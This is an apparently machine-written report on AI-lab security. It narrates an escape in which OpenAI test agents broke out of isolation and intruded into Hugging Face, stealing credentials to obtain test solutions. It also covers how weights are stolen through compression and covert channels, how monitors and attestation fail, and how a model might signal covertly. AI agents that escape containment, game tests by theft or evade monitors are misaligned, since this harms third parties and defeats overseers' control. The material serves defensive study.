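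A security team can gradually become less vigilant in the same way. If a backup program sets off an alarm every night, the team starts to ignore it, and after a year nobody would notice if something else were setting it off. It helps to write down in advance which result would make the team stop, because a limit set before people are under pressure is harder to explain away.

Engineers can also make changes faster than reviewers can check them. If engineers make 200 changes a week and reviewers can check 150, the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 2,600 in a year. Hiring more reviewers clears the backlog, but some gaps come from combinations of changes. OpenAI's report on the July intrusion describes accidental gaps that arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Two hundred changes form 19,900 pairs, which is more than any team can examine. Testing the resulting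 system is more practical, for example by trying every hour to reach the internet from inside the weight enclave. The test will catch a new opening whichever changes caused it, as long as somebody thought of testing that route.

### Do weak controls invite intruders?

People often say that a weak control invites intrusion. Whether this is true depends on how the intruder picks a target.

Opportunistic attackers search the whole internet for one weakness and exploit it wherever they find it. The attackers of Ray clusters did this, using automated tools to find servers that would run their code. The scanners try everyone, so the weakness determines who is harmed but doesn't cause the attempt. It also attracts further intruders afterwards, as the fights between rival groups show.

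The longer a service is exposed, the more likely opportunistic attackers are to find it. Suppose scanners looking for a particular flaw reach each address once every ten days on average, at random times. A service left open for three days has a 26% chance of being found, and one left open for three months is almost certain to be found. Closing the service removes nearly all of this risk, much more than hiding it behind an unusual name or address does.

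A targeted attacker chooses a company for its value and then looks for a way in, so a strong control may only send the attacker to another route. Closing one weakness still helps, but the benefit depends on how much harder the next-easiest route is.

Wiz's two discoveries show that opportunists and targeted attackers can find the same kind of weakness. Wiz found Microsoft's link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage, and DeepSeek's database after deciding to examine DeepSeek. Criminals could have done either. An article in Communications of the ACM quotes a warning that DeepSeek's database was open to anyone, from unsophisticated hobbyists to highly organised groups. An opportunist can also sell access to someone with a particular target in mind, so a company can't assume that a random intruder will remain a small problem.

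AI agents blur the distinction further, because they can examine one company as thoroughly as a scanner examines the internet. If each path into a company has a 0.5% chance of working, independent of the others, an attacker who tries 20 paths has about a 10% chance of getting in, and one who tries 1,000 has about a 99% chance. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion after July 2026, writing that fast automated attacks make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

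"Invite" is therefore a fair word for an open service on the internet, although intruders would have tried to get in anyway. It is misleading for a company like Hugging Face, which the intruders wanted to enter because of what they thought it held.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The intruders were OpenAI test agents that had escaped from an isolated environment. They had inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, including some preparation outside its systems. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds.

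The layer between untrusted data and production failed first. Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers then process it. A malicious dataset made these servers expose secrets and later run the intruders' code. A filter restricted where a dataset could fetch its contents from, but it didn't cover every kind of source.

Hugging Face could not have refused strangers' data without closing its business. *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) quotes the developer Martin Alderson, who says the company has more interfaces than he can count that run untrusted models and code. Some of them will have flaws, so a safer design assumes that attackers will take over the processing server and leaves nothing there worth stealing. It would process each dataset on a machine with no credentials and no route to other systems, then erase the machine. AI data centres face the same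 problem whenever they clean text collected from the web.

From the captured servers, the intruders could reach credentials for the company's cloud account and a signing key that let them issue their own valid identity documents. They also found a key to the company's private network. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the intruders relied mostly on exposed service credentials once they could run code. Hugging Face knew the danger of stored secrets because it had detected unauthorised access to some in 2024, in a service for sharing AI apps (Gülen, 2024, *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked*).

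Several clusters accepted the same shared account, and a configuration mistake had given that account full administrator rights. Late on Saturday evening, the intruders used its credential to take control of several clusters at once. The separation between clusters should have contained the damage, but the shared account was a common cause of failure, so the clusters counted as a single layer against anyone who held the credential. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the intruders took under 13 hours to reach this level of control.

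The intruders also gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code. This could have led to thousands more intrusions, because other companies build on its software. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, and the published packages matched their expected fingerprints. The confirmed losses were fairly small for such wide access. The intruders got five datasets that held test solutions and read an internal database without altering it, and network records ruled out bulk copying. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

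Detection failed at a late step, after several security tools had produced signals during the intrusion. According to noze, nobody raised the severity of the alerts, and the signals were not connected in time. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the company's AI system did connect them, but the alert never reached the staff on call. In both accounts, the tools produced signals but the people who could have acted didn't know they needed to. This was the weekend problem in Schwartau's condition, and it occurred at a company that already had automated triage. Staff cut off the intruders' network access on Monday.

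The repairs went layer by layer:

| Layer | What failed | What Hugging Face changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Uploaded datasets could run code in production | It closed the paths through which they did so |
| Credentials | A captured server could obtain cloud credentials | It blocked programs in the cluster from the service that issues them |
| Clusters | The intruders could start powerful programs of their own | It rebuilt the captured machines and tightened the rules on what may run |
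| Secrets | Many keys were in the intruders' hands | It replaced the affected keys, then began replacing others as a precaution |
| Alerting | Serious signals did not reach anyone in time | A serious signal now pages a responder at any hour |

The company was justified in replacing more keys than it knew had been stolen. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and staff found the rest after decoding the intruders' traffic. If the company had replaced only the first quarter, the intruders could have used the others to get back in. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked.

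The same post-mortem argues that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents, whereas the SANS Internet Storm Center thinks the remedy is still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring. They disagree less than it seems. The agents exploited some previously unknown flaws, which hygiene cannot fix. But an account with the right permissions would probably have kept them in one cluster, and noze considers the account's permissions more important than any of those flaws.

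Most of these details come from the two companies involved, and both had reasons to present themselves well. Outsiders have checked part of the account. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Breached Company (2026), a little-known news site, finds that the published reports agree on the forensic facts.

### The alert on 27 June

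OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the tests continue | |
| 5 July | After a service fails, staff find that agents have taken control of it | |
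| 7 July | The tests resume after repairs | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents move through several clusters until staff cut them off |
| 16 July | | The company announces an intrusion by unknown AI agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | A new alert starts an investigation | |
| 20 July | Staff find stolen Hugging Face credentials and stop the tests | The company replies that it has already replaced two of them |

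On 27 June, the tool had detected a program searching the research network for open services. The responders correctly traced this to a security test in which agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had planned. On-call staff then advised that the test didn't have to stop. That decision was the monitoring step that failed, while the other six had arguably worked.

This may be normalisation of deviance, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things and strange activity from one is easy to accept. OpenAI's account also supports a simpler explanation, that knowledge of the warning signs was scattered. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May, and others investigated the alert in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the agents' communication was. If no single person had seen all the warning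 signs, the problem could have been missed without anyone growing used to them. Both explanations may be true, and they call for different remedies. Limits fixed in advance work against habit, while scattered knowledge requires one place where every team reports such events.

On cost alone, there was a good case for stopping the test. If it was running on 100 accelerators at $3 an hour each and an investigation took six hours, the lost computing time would have cost $1,800. Even if only one such alert in 100 were real, stopping would have been worthwhile to prevent any loss above $180,000. Delays to researchers' work would add to the cost, but interrupting a test still costs much less than interrupting a large training run. However, much of the potential loss would have fallen on Hugging Face rather than OpenAI, and the people on call may not have considered it.

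The delay also harmed OpenAI. Axios reports that before the tests stopped, agents had gained administrator rights over part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the records that defenders rely on, so a monitoring system's credentials should be kept out of reach of the machines it monitors.

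### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's staff responded by blocking the test from running anywhere, rebuilding the compromised cluster and, at first, denying research programs all outbound access. By 23 July they reported that every job using the family of models mainly responsible had stopped, but on 29 July they shut down one more version, which was in light use. A company that wants to stop a model quickly therefore needs a complete list of where its copies are running, which is hard to compile during an incident.

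The lasting changes to the network follow the idea of independent layers. Risky programs now have to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the virtual machine and the cluster. OpenAI is also restricting or replacing the shared services that these programs can reach, so that none offers an easier way around the controls. Additional controls are meant to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits, since a program that could change them would not be confined by them. The report does not explain who administers the two sets of network controls or which login they use, so it is unclear whether the sets are truly independent.

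For monitoring, OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys, and probes that regularly check whether the controls still work. It is also extending software that scans the agents' written reasoning in real time for signs of deception or attempts to get past safeguards. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for. A human team had also received a correct alert two weeks before the breach, and might have responded to a second one in the same way.

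The new rule on what happens after an alert is therefore more important. The software should notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The pause is now a fail-safe default, because staff need a reason to continue a test, whereas on 27 June they needed one to stop it. It still depends on people, although CyberScoop describes it as automatic. OpenAI was still developing a system to end tests when nobody answers a page, and a tool that can halt every test of a given type across the company.

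If a rule like this interrupts experiments for 20 false alarms a week, researchers will ask for exceptions, and responders may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. The company could guard against this by having a second team recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts and by publishing internally how many pauses turned out to be necessary.

OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems, inform outsiders and approve a restart. On-call staff can then stop a test without guessing whether they have the authority, and a researcher with a deadline can't informally overrule them.

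The most ambitious change is to have AI agents continuously attack OpenAI's research environment to find gaps before an intruder does. Continuous testing suits an environment that changes faster than people can review it. But these agents need much the same skills as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and they could escape through any gap they find. They need tighter confinement than the programs they test, and a person outside their reach who can switch them off.

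## Keeping model weights inside: zones, air gaps and outbound limits

One of OpenAI's first steps after the July intrusion was to deny its research programs all outbound access. A company can't work that way for long, because results have to leave the computers that produce them. But a large model's weights are far larger than most results, so a limit on outgoing data can block the weights but let the results through. Thiergart and colleagues combine such a limit with a network with no outside connection.

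### A network inside a network

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to develop, train and internally use their most sensitive models on such a network. It can include several data centres and offices in a city such as San Francisco, so engineers don't have to live near the accelerators.

Each weight enclave inside this network has to fit in one building. A company may have several enclaves but must not connect them by network. An intruder who takes over an engineer's office computer has crossed the air gap but is still outside the enclave. The enclave's boundary lets in only signed code and requests to the model, and lets out only a small amount of data.

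The term "air gap" applies only loosely to a network that joins distant buildings. The cables may cross land that the company doesn't control, so the network's isolation depends on a pair of encryptors from different suppliers at each site. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether even these can protect long-distance links against the most capable states. They also leave open how to provide spares for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

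Screening in staging areas covers any outside data a model might read, including images, audio, program code and configuration files. Thresholds are stricter for training data and for code that runs the infrastructure. Detectors often flag too much for reviewers to read in full, in which case reviewers can check just a sample. If a detector flags 0.1% of 100 million documents, a reviewer who reads 200 a day needs 500 working days to read them all. The company also records which detector version screened each file, so that it can rescan old data when detectors improve. A model may already have learned from the bad files by then, so it helps to know which models used them.

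### The arithmetic of an outbound limit

An outbound limit is an enforced cap on how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time. A thief who can use the whole of it needs

t = 8 × S ÷ (k × R)

where t is the time in seconds, S is the size of the weights in bytes (a byte is eight bits), k is how many times smaller the thief can make them by compression, and R is the cap in bits per second.

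One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. Sending it out of the data centre takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a normal speed inside a data centre. At 1 megabit per second, which is slower than most home connections, it takes about 93 days. Compressing the weights tenfold cuts that to about nine days.

| Outbound cap | 1 terabyte | After tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |
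| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 93 days |

An outbound limit sets a minimum time for copying the weights out, which the defender can calculate. This makes it an exception to Schwartau's doubt that anyone could measure how long a computer network would hold out against an attacker. Whether that time is long enough depends on how quickly somebody notices the intruder. In Mandiant's cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and the median for espionage was 122 days. Nine days is shorter than both medians. Ninety-three days is much longer than the first but shorter than the second, so a site that fears state spies should probably set its cap well below 1 megabit per second.

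Companies often compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress the weights further, because the stolen copy can work badly at first as long as some extra training repairs it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) stored each weight of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model in 1.15 bits instead of 16, which is about fourteenfold compression, though they call it sixteenfold. The repair took about 0.01% as much text as the original training, and the model then scored 54.9% on a broad knowledge test, against 56.5% before compression.

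A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per number, but its repair used only a twentieth as much text. Brown and colleagues think 160-fold compression may be possible for a model ten times larger, but they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. These results don't show how far a leading model could be compressed, but a cautious operator should still plan for more than tenfold compression.

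If an attacker could compress one terabyte of model weights sixteenfold, outbound traffic would have to be capped at about 16 kilobits per second for the theft to take a year. That cap would still allow about 170 megabytes a day, or nearly 30 million words of plain text, which is plenty for a research group that mostly needs written answers and measurements.

### What has to be true for the limit to work

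The weights must be much larger than the output that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails. To keep the output small, they suggest that the enclave remove the model's written reasoning and send only the answer, or combine many results into one. The enclave can also send out only the plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside then carries out.

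The cap has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out. If 10,000 servers could each send 1 megabit per second, together they could send a terabyte in about 13 minutes, so the cap belongs at their shared exit. The management network, a backup link or a forgotten wireless card may provide a second path. Monitoring can also provide a path out. A cluster that produces 144 gigabytes of network summaries a day would need about 13 megabits per second to export them, 13 times the cap in the main example. Defenders therefore have to analyse most of their records inside the enclave and send out only alerts.

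Hardware must enforce the cap, because an intruder with administrator's rights can change a software setting. For instance, an operator could use a link whose equipment physically cannot exceed the cap. The limit then holds even if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the cap, since the right one depends on the model's size and the attackers the company expects. The NIST control they build on also calls for regular tests, for example by trying to send a harmless file of known size along every route and timing it.

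### Anthropic's controls of May 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had outbound limits in use before this draft appeared. On 22 May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is outgoing traffic) as part of ASL-3, a stricter set of protections introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. If unusual traffic suggests that someone is stealing weights, security systems can block it. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed, even after compromising much of the company's other systems.

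Anthropic's full report on ASL-3 describes the outbound limits as more experimental than the company's other new controls, which numbered more than 100. Setting the limits had already improved detection, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. The report also presents the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it says may eventually be necessary.

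ASL-3 doesn't aim to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders who can get access to the weights. In 2025 Anthropic was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. An exception to an outbound limit opens a second path out, so the exceptions may matter more than the limit itself. The report gives no figures for the limit or the exceptions.

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that the company had worked on improving the protections ever since. The statement covers the whole standard, so readers can infer little from it about how strict the outbound limits have become.

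There is less evidence about other companies. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and former heads of security at Google DeepMind and Google Cloud for contributing to their draft, but note that these contributors don't necessarily agree with all of it. Guo and Tomlinson mention gateways that limit traffic in both directions as an option for some high-security AI data centres, but don't name a site that has them. This shows that there is interest in the idea, but doesn't show how many companies use it.

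### A model with millions of users

Outbound limits are weakest for a model that the public uses. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the total is 3 terabytes a day, almost as much as the 3.6 terabytes that Brown and colleagues assume for the weights of a model like GPT-4. A cap just high enough for that traffic would let the weights out in 29 hours.

A real thief couldn't fill the whole connection, because the traffic has to look like ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to 200,000 false accounts, using a tenth of each answer. With text alone, the theft would take more than 16 years, or about 188 days if the weights were compressed 32-fold, a level they call extreme. If each account also received one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take less than four days.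 They therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce images and speech, with only a narrow connection between them.

The estimate assumes a fixed 0.1% chance of detection each day, however much data the thief sends. A thief who sends more data is surely easier to notice, so the figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting a theft.

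An operator can also check a model's answers by recalculating them. A language model picks each token partly at random, but a second computer with the same random numbers can repeat the calculation to check that the tokens match. Small innocent differences remain because chips round numbers slightly differently. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) found that, with this check, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic without being caught. For a one-terabyte model whose daily traffic is about as large as its weights, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

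The tests used models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest. The check works only if the intruder can't reach the second computer. It slows a theft but doesn't rule it out, because a thief who compressed the weights sixteenfold would need only about 12 days to get them out.

Shrinking the legitimate answers allows a lower cap on outbound data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely, then compressed them to about 3% of their original size. In the example above, this would shrink the daily text from 3 terabytes to 90 gigabytes. With the cap lowered to match, the uncompressed weights would take 40 days to leave.

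They also tried a more radical method, in which a weak model outside talks to the user and asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions, each answered with a single bit. On easier tests, the weak model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed but a stronger model could solve, and on harder tests 7% to 38%. But much of the improvement came from the weak model reconsidering its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23% of these failures with the strong model's replies and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition problems, it did better without the strong model's help. The method can't yet replace direct access to the strong model.

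In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) left open whether a company could serve users at all at the highest level of protection. The later draft avoids the problem by assuming that the most advanced models will be valuable mainly for research inside the company, so they need no public connection. A company that depends on subscriptions may find that assumption hard to accept.

### Several sites and data on drives

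Companies spread training over several data centres because one site may not have enough power and cooling. If two sites each train a copy of a one-terabyte model, they have to exchange updates roughly as large as the model, and in ordinary training this happens at every step. One exchange would take 93 days under a cap of 1 megabit per second.

Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for anything too large for the cap. A courier who carries one terabyte a day moves an average of 93 megabits per second, which is far more than the cap allows but far too slow for normal training across sites. They suggest one possibility, which they call speculative, for reinforcement learning, where a model improves by practising tasks and receiving scores. Each site might work alone for a day before couriers bring the results together. Otherwise a company has to train in one very large building,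 where a single fire or power failure can stop all training. The rule could change if somebody shows that encrypted links are safe enough.

Drives also weaken the outbound limit they are meant to preserve, because a 20-terabyte drive holds as much as a 1-megabit-per-second link can send in five years. Encryption protects a stolen drive only if the thief can't also get the key, so the drive and key should travel separately and under different people's control.

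Updates also come in on drives, which can carry malware as they did with Stuxnet. Each drive should therefore go through the staging area first. Once a drive has entered an enclave, it is probably safest to destroy it there rather than let it out again. This is wasteful, but a drive costs very little compared with a model.

### Small files and slow leaks

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes. Sending it out through a 1-megabit-per-second cap takes 31 hours, or less than eight after ordinary fourfold compression. Thiergart points out in a talk that a valuable research secret may be only a few lines of code, which would leave in a fraction of a second. A password would leave just as quickly. An outbound limit therefore protects large models and almost nothing else, so a company that relies on it still has to control who can read its methods and keys.

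A large model can also leak slowly. Rinberg, Karvonen and their co-authors note that if a theft takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having. This is reassuring for a company that replaces its models every few months, but less so if the danger lies in what the model can do. A model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears.

Brown and colleagues tested ways to change the weights themselves. Extra training to make them harder to compress increased their compressed size by only 3% to 10%. Another idea was to rearrange the weights regularly, without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. They found an easy way to undo the rearrangement for one layer of a model, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

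A hidden mark that recorded the time and place of each copy did better. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but the tests didn't cover deliberate removal by a thief. The mark doesn't prevent theft, but it may let the owner identify which site leaked.

### What an air gap does not stop

An air gap prevents an intruder from sending commands over the internet to a machine inside, but Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among attack routes. People who work inside can carry data out or let someone else in. A supplier may deliver a server that an attacker has already altered. Such a server can do harm without a connection, by spoiling a training run on a set date.

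Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with the work they do, so someone outside may be able to pick up information without a cable connection. Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks around the machines that handle the weights, and no wireless devices in the secure area. They also consider the possibility that an advanced model might deliberately vary these signals to communicate.

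An air gap does not keep out poisoned training data if the company approves the data and brings it in. If the model's answers leave the network, people outside can still use them to train an imitation.

### Can researchers work this way?

Someone on an air-gapped network can't look up an error message online or quickly install a new package. Thiergart, who helps to lead the group that wrote the draft, said in 2025 that dividing up information as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that their best engineers wouldn't agree to move to the desert to be near a data centre. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the laboratories' own security teams want better protection but try not to slow development, for fear that a careful company will lose to a careless competitor.

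Supporters of isolation reply that armies have long written software on isolated networks. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* (a CISO is a company's head of security) argues that isolation will hurt productivity much less if a company prepares early. If it waits until security is critical, its engineers will have to use whatever the security team can set up quickly. The piece suggests experiments, such as a new office for employees who like working from home.

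Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on how much it slows research. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its rivals and isolation slows its research by 20%. It loses 2.4 months of progress in a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, isolation is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. With a 5% slowdown, the threshold falls to 10 points. This calculation understates the case for isolation because it counts only the race between companies and leaves out what a thief might do with the model. Neither Thiergart's talk nor the draft gives a measured slowdown, but a company could estimate it by running a trial with one research team for a few months.

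An outbound limit around the weights mainly affects people who need to move large files out, whereas an air gap affects everyone who uses the internet at work. It therefore seems sensible to start with the limit, as Anthropic did, and the exceptions that staff request will show how much an air gap would disrupt their work. Until the company adds an air gap, however, an intruder who gets in can still direct the attack from outside and change methods whenever one fails.

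## Hardware that proves what it is running

Encrypted weights that a courier brings into an enclave are useless until a machine there gets the key, so whoever holds the key has to decide which machines may have it. That decision has to rest on evidence from the chip itself, because an intruder who controls a server's operating system can make it falsely report that the server is sound.

### From a burned-in key to readable weights

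Suppose an accelerator is about to load a model whose encrypted weights are on the server's disk. An intruder may control the host (the server's main processor and its software). *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes most of the following sequence for a Huawei accelerator.

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker burns a secret key into the accelerator. Software can't extract this key, and the chip derives its other keys from it. The key and the circuits that guard it are the hardware root of trust, on which every later step depends.
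2. When the accelerator starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and refuses to run anything else. It also records a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware, called a measurement.
3. The owner of the weights sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator returns this number and the measurement, signed with a key derived from the burned-in one. This reply is the attestation. The random number stops an intruder from reusing a reply that the machine gave last month.
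4. A program called the verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement is on a list of approved versions.
5. If both checks succeed, the owner releases the decryption key in a form that only this accelerator can read. In Ascend-CC, the owner and the accelerator instead agree on a shared key, and the owner encrypts the weights with it.
6. The host copies the encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory. The accelerator then cuts off the host's access to that memory, and only afterwards decrypts the weights.
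7. The accelerator encrypts its results before it lets the host read them.

In step 6, Ascend-CC starts decrypting the weights only after its memory manager confirms that the host has lost access, because decrypting them earlier would give an intruder a moment to copy them.

The verifier needs as much protection as the key. Anyone who can add a measurement to its approved list can get malicious firmware accepted, so two people should approve each change, and the host's administrators shouldn't run the verifier.

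### What the verifier doesn't learn

A successful attestation shows that a genuine chip started with a particular version of its firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. If an approved version has a bug that lets an intruder take over, the measurement still matches. Using the bug after start-up doesn't change the measurement, because the accelerator has already recorded it. Thiergart and colleagues ask for repeated attestation and logs that reveal tampering. These should catch a machine that restarts with the wrong firmware, but not necessarily one that an intruder has taken over since it started.

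Attestation may also omit equipment that the accelerator relies on. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which are connected by a switch that several customers can share. A customer could verify the virtual machine and the accelerators' protected mode, but not the software that controls the switch or the routes programmed into it.

The evidence a machine gives about what it is running can be false. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software. Anyone with this secret may be able to sign false statements about the machine. A later update can stop others from extracting the secret, but anyone who has already extracted it will still have it. Tom's Hardware describes another 2026 attack on AMD processors, called Fabricked, which let a malicious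 cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access. Operators should therefore limit outbound data from the systems that hold the weights, even if every machine passes its checks.

### Who guards the protected region

Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but accelerators normally need unencrypted data to calculate with. On an ordinary server, a model's weights are also unencrypted in the host's memory and on the connections between chips. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside a trusted execution environment, a protected region that the rest of the machine can't read.

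*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of servers on which the protected region has two parts. Intel's TDX encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds, and Nvidia's confidential mode protects the accelerators. The system also encrypts traffic between the processor and the accelerators, and among the accelerators.

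Asad and Grunseid write that the weights also stay encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Yin and Wang disagree, citing earlier research that found the accelerator blocks outside access to this memory but does not encrypt it. Their own measurements fit this, since calculations on data already in the accelerator ran at almost full speed. If they are right, a physical attacker who could tap that memory could read the weights, though the difference matters little against an intruder on the network.

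The processor and the accelerator look like two layers, but Blackwell's protection depends on the processor's, so a failure there can defeat both.

Ascend-CC trusts only the accelerator, but the host still chooses which operations the accelerator performs. A hostile host could add an instruction to copy some of the weights into an answer. To prevent this, the model's owner calculates a cryptographic tag from the approved programs in their correct order. Before decrypting the weights, the accelerator recalculates the tag and checks that each task points to the right program. It also blocks debugging commands, which engineers can use to inspect memory.

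Dhar and colleagues built the design by changing the firmware of an Ascend 910A, so it needed no new hardware. But their security analysis is informal, and they exclude attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The chip had 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with 70 billion parameters. Excluding the host is the better principle for a weight enclave, but Blackwell's approach works on commercial servers with eight accelerators.

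### The cost in speed

The cost of confidential computing depends heavily on the software. The figures below compare the same hardware with and without protection.

| Study | Hardware | Work | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Four B200s | Answers from MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Eight B200s | The same model | About 3% |
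| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One B200, standard software | Answers from Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Eight B200s | Training models with 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | B300s, before software changes | Answers from several models | 13–27% |
| Dhar and colleagues, July 2024 | Ascend 910A | Answers from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters | 0.028% |

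The arithmetic inside the accelerator hardly slows down. Most of the loss in answering requests comes from communication between the host and the accelerator, which confidential mode encrypts. Asad and Grunseid found that every command to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software issued about 185 commands for each step of generating text:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

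In one measurement, protection lengthened a step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, which cut output by a third. Bundling the host's commands removes most of this delay. In a simplified test, protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the host sent every command separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them as one bundle.

Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by changing a single setting. They also cut the time to load a model with 120 billion parameters from 287 seconds to 8.4, which would help a cluster that often restarts failed servers. However, the same software lost about 10% on a slower Nvidia accelerator and 26% on the B300, because the B300 is faster but its encrypted connection is not. Future chips could therefore make the problem worse.

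The training slowdown is harder to remove, because it comes from encrypting the traffic between accelerators. If throughput falls by 10% to 13%, a 90-day training run takes 10 to 13 days longer. Neither Blackwell study measured traffic between servers, so the slowdown in a cluster of thousands of accelerators is unknown.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable performance loss on the H100, an older accelerator, but the larger of the two models tested could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected. Operators should therefore test their own models at full load before deciding how many accelerators to buy.

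Both Blackwell studies come from companies with an interest in the technology, Confidential.ai and Phala. The studies measured its speed but didn't test whether its protection holds. Yin and Wang's main figures also come from single runs. The table doesn't show that confidential mode makes it harder for engineers to find out why a job is slow. Nvidia disables some timing and profiling tools in that mode because they could leak protected data.

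### The memory attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected processor memory: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker opens the server and places a device between the processor and its memory modules. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on an older type of memory with equipment that cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). TEE.fail worked on current DDR5 memory with equipment that cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker also had to control the operating system's core (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

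The attacks exploit a compromise in the encryption's design. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, identical data at the same memory address looks the same in encrypted form until the key changes. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore learn about the data from repetitions. An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write, but it protected only a small part of the memory. Server designs have to cover far more.

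TEE.fail also affects accelerators, because their confidential computing relies on the host processor. TEE.fail extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations, and SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use such keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI work without protection. In the earlier example, the weights' owner would see a valid attestation and release the key to an unprotected machine.

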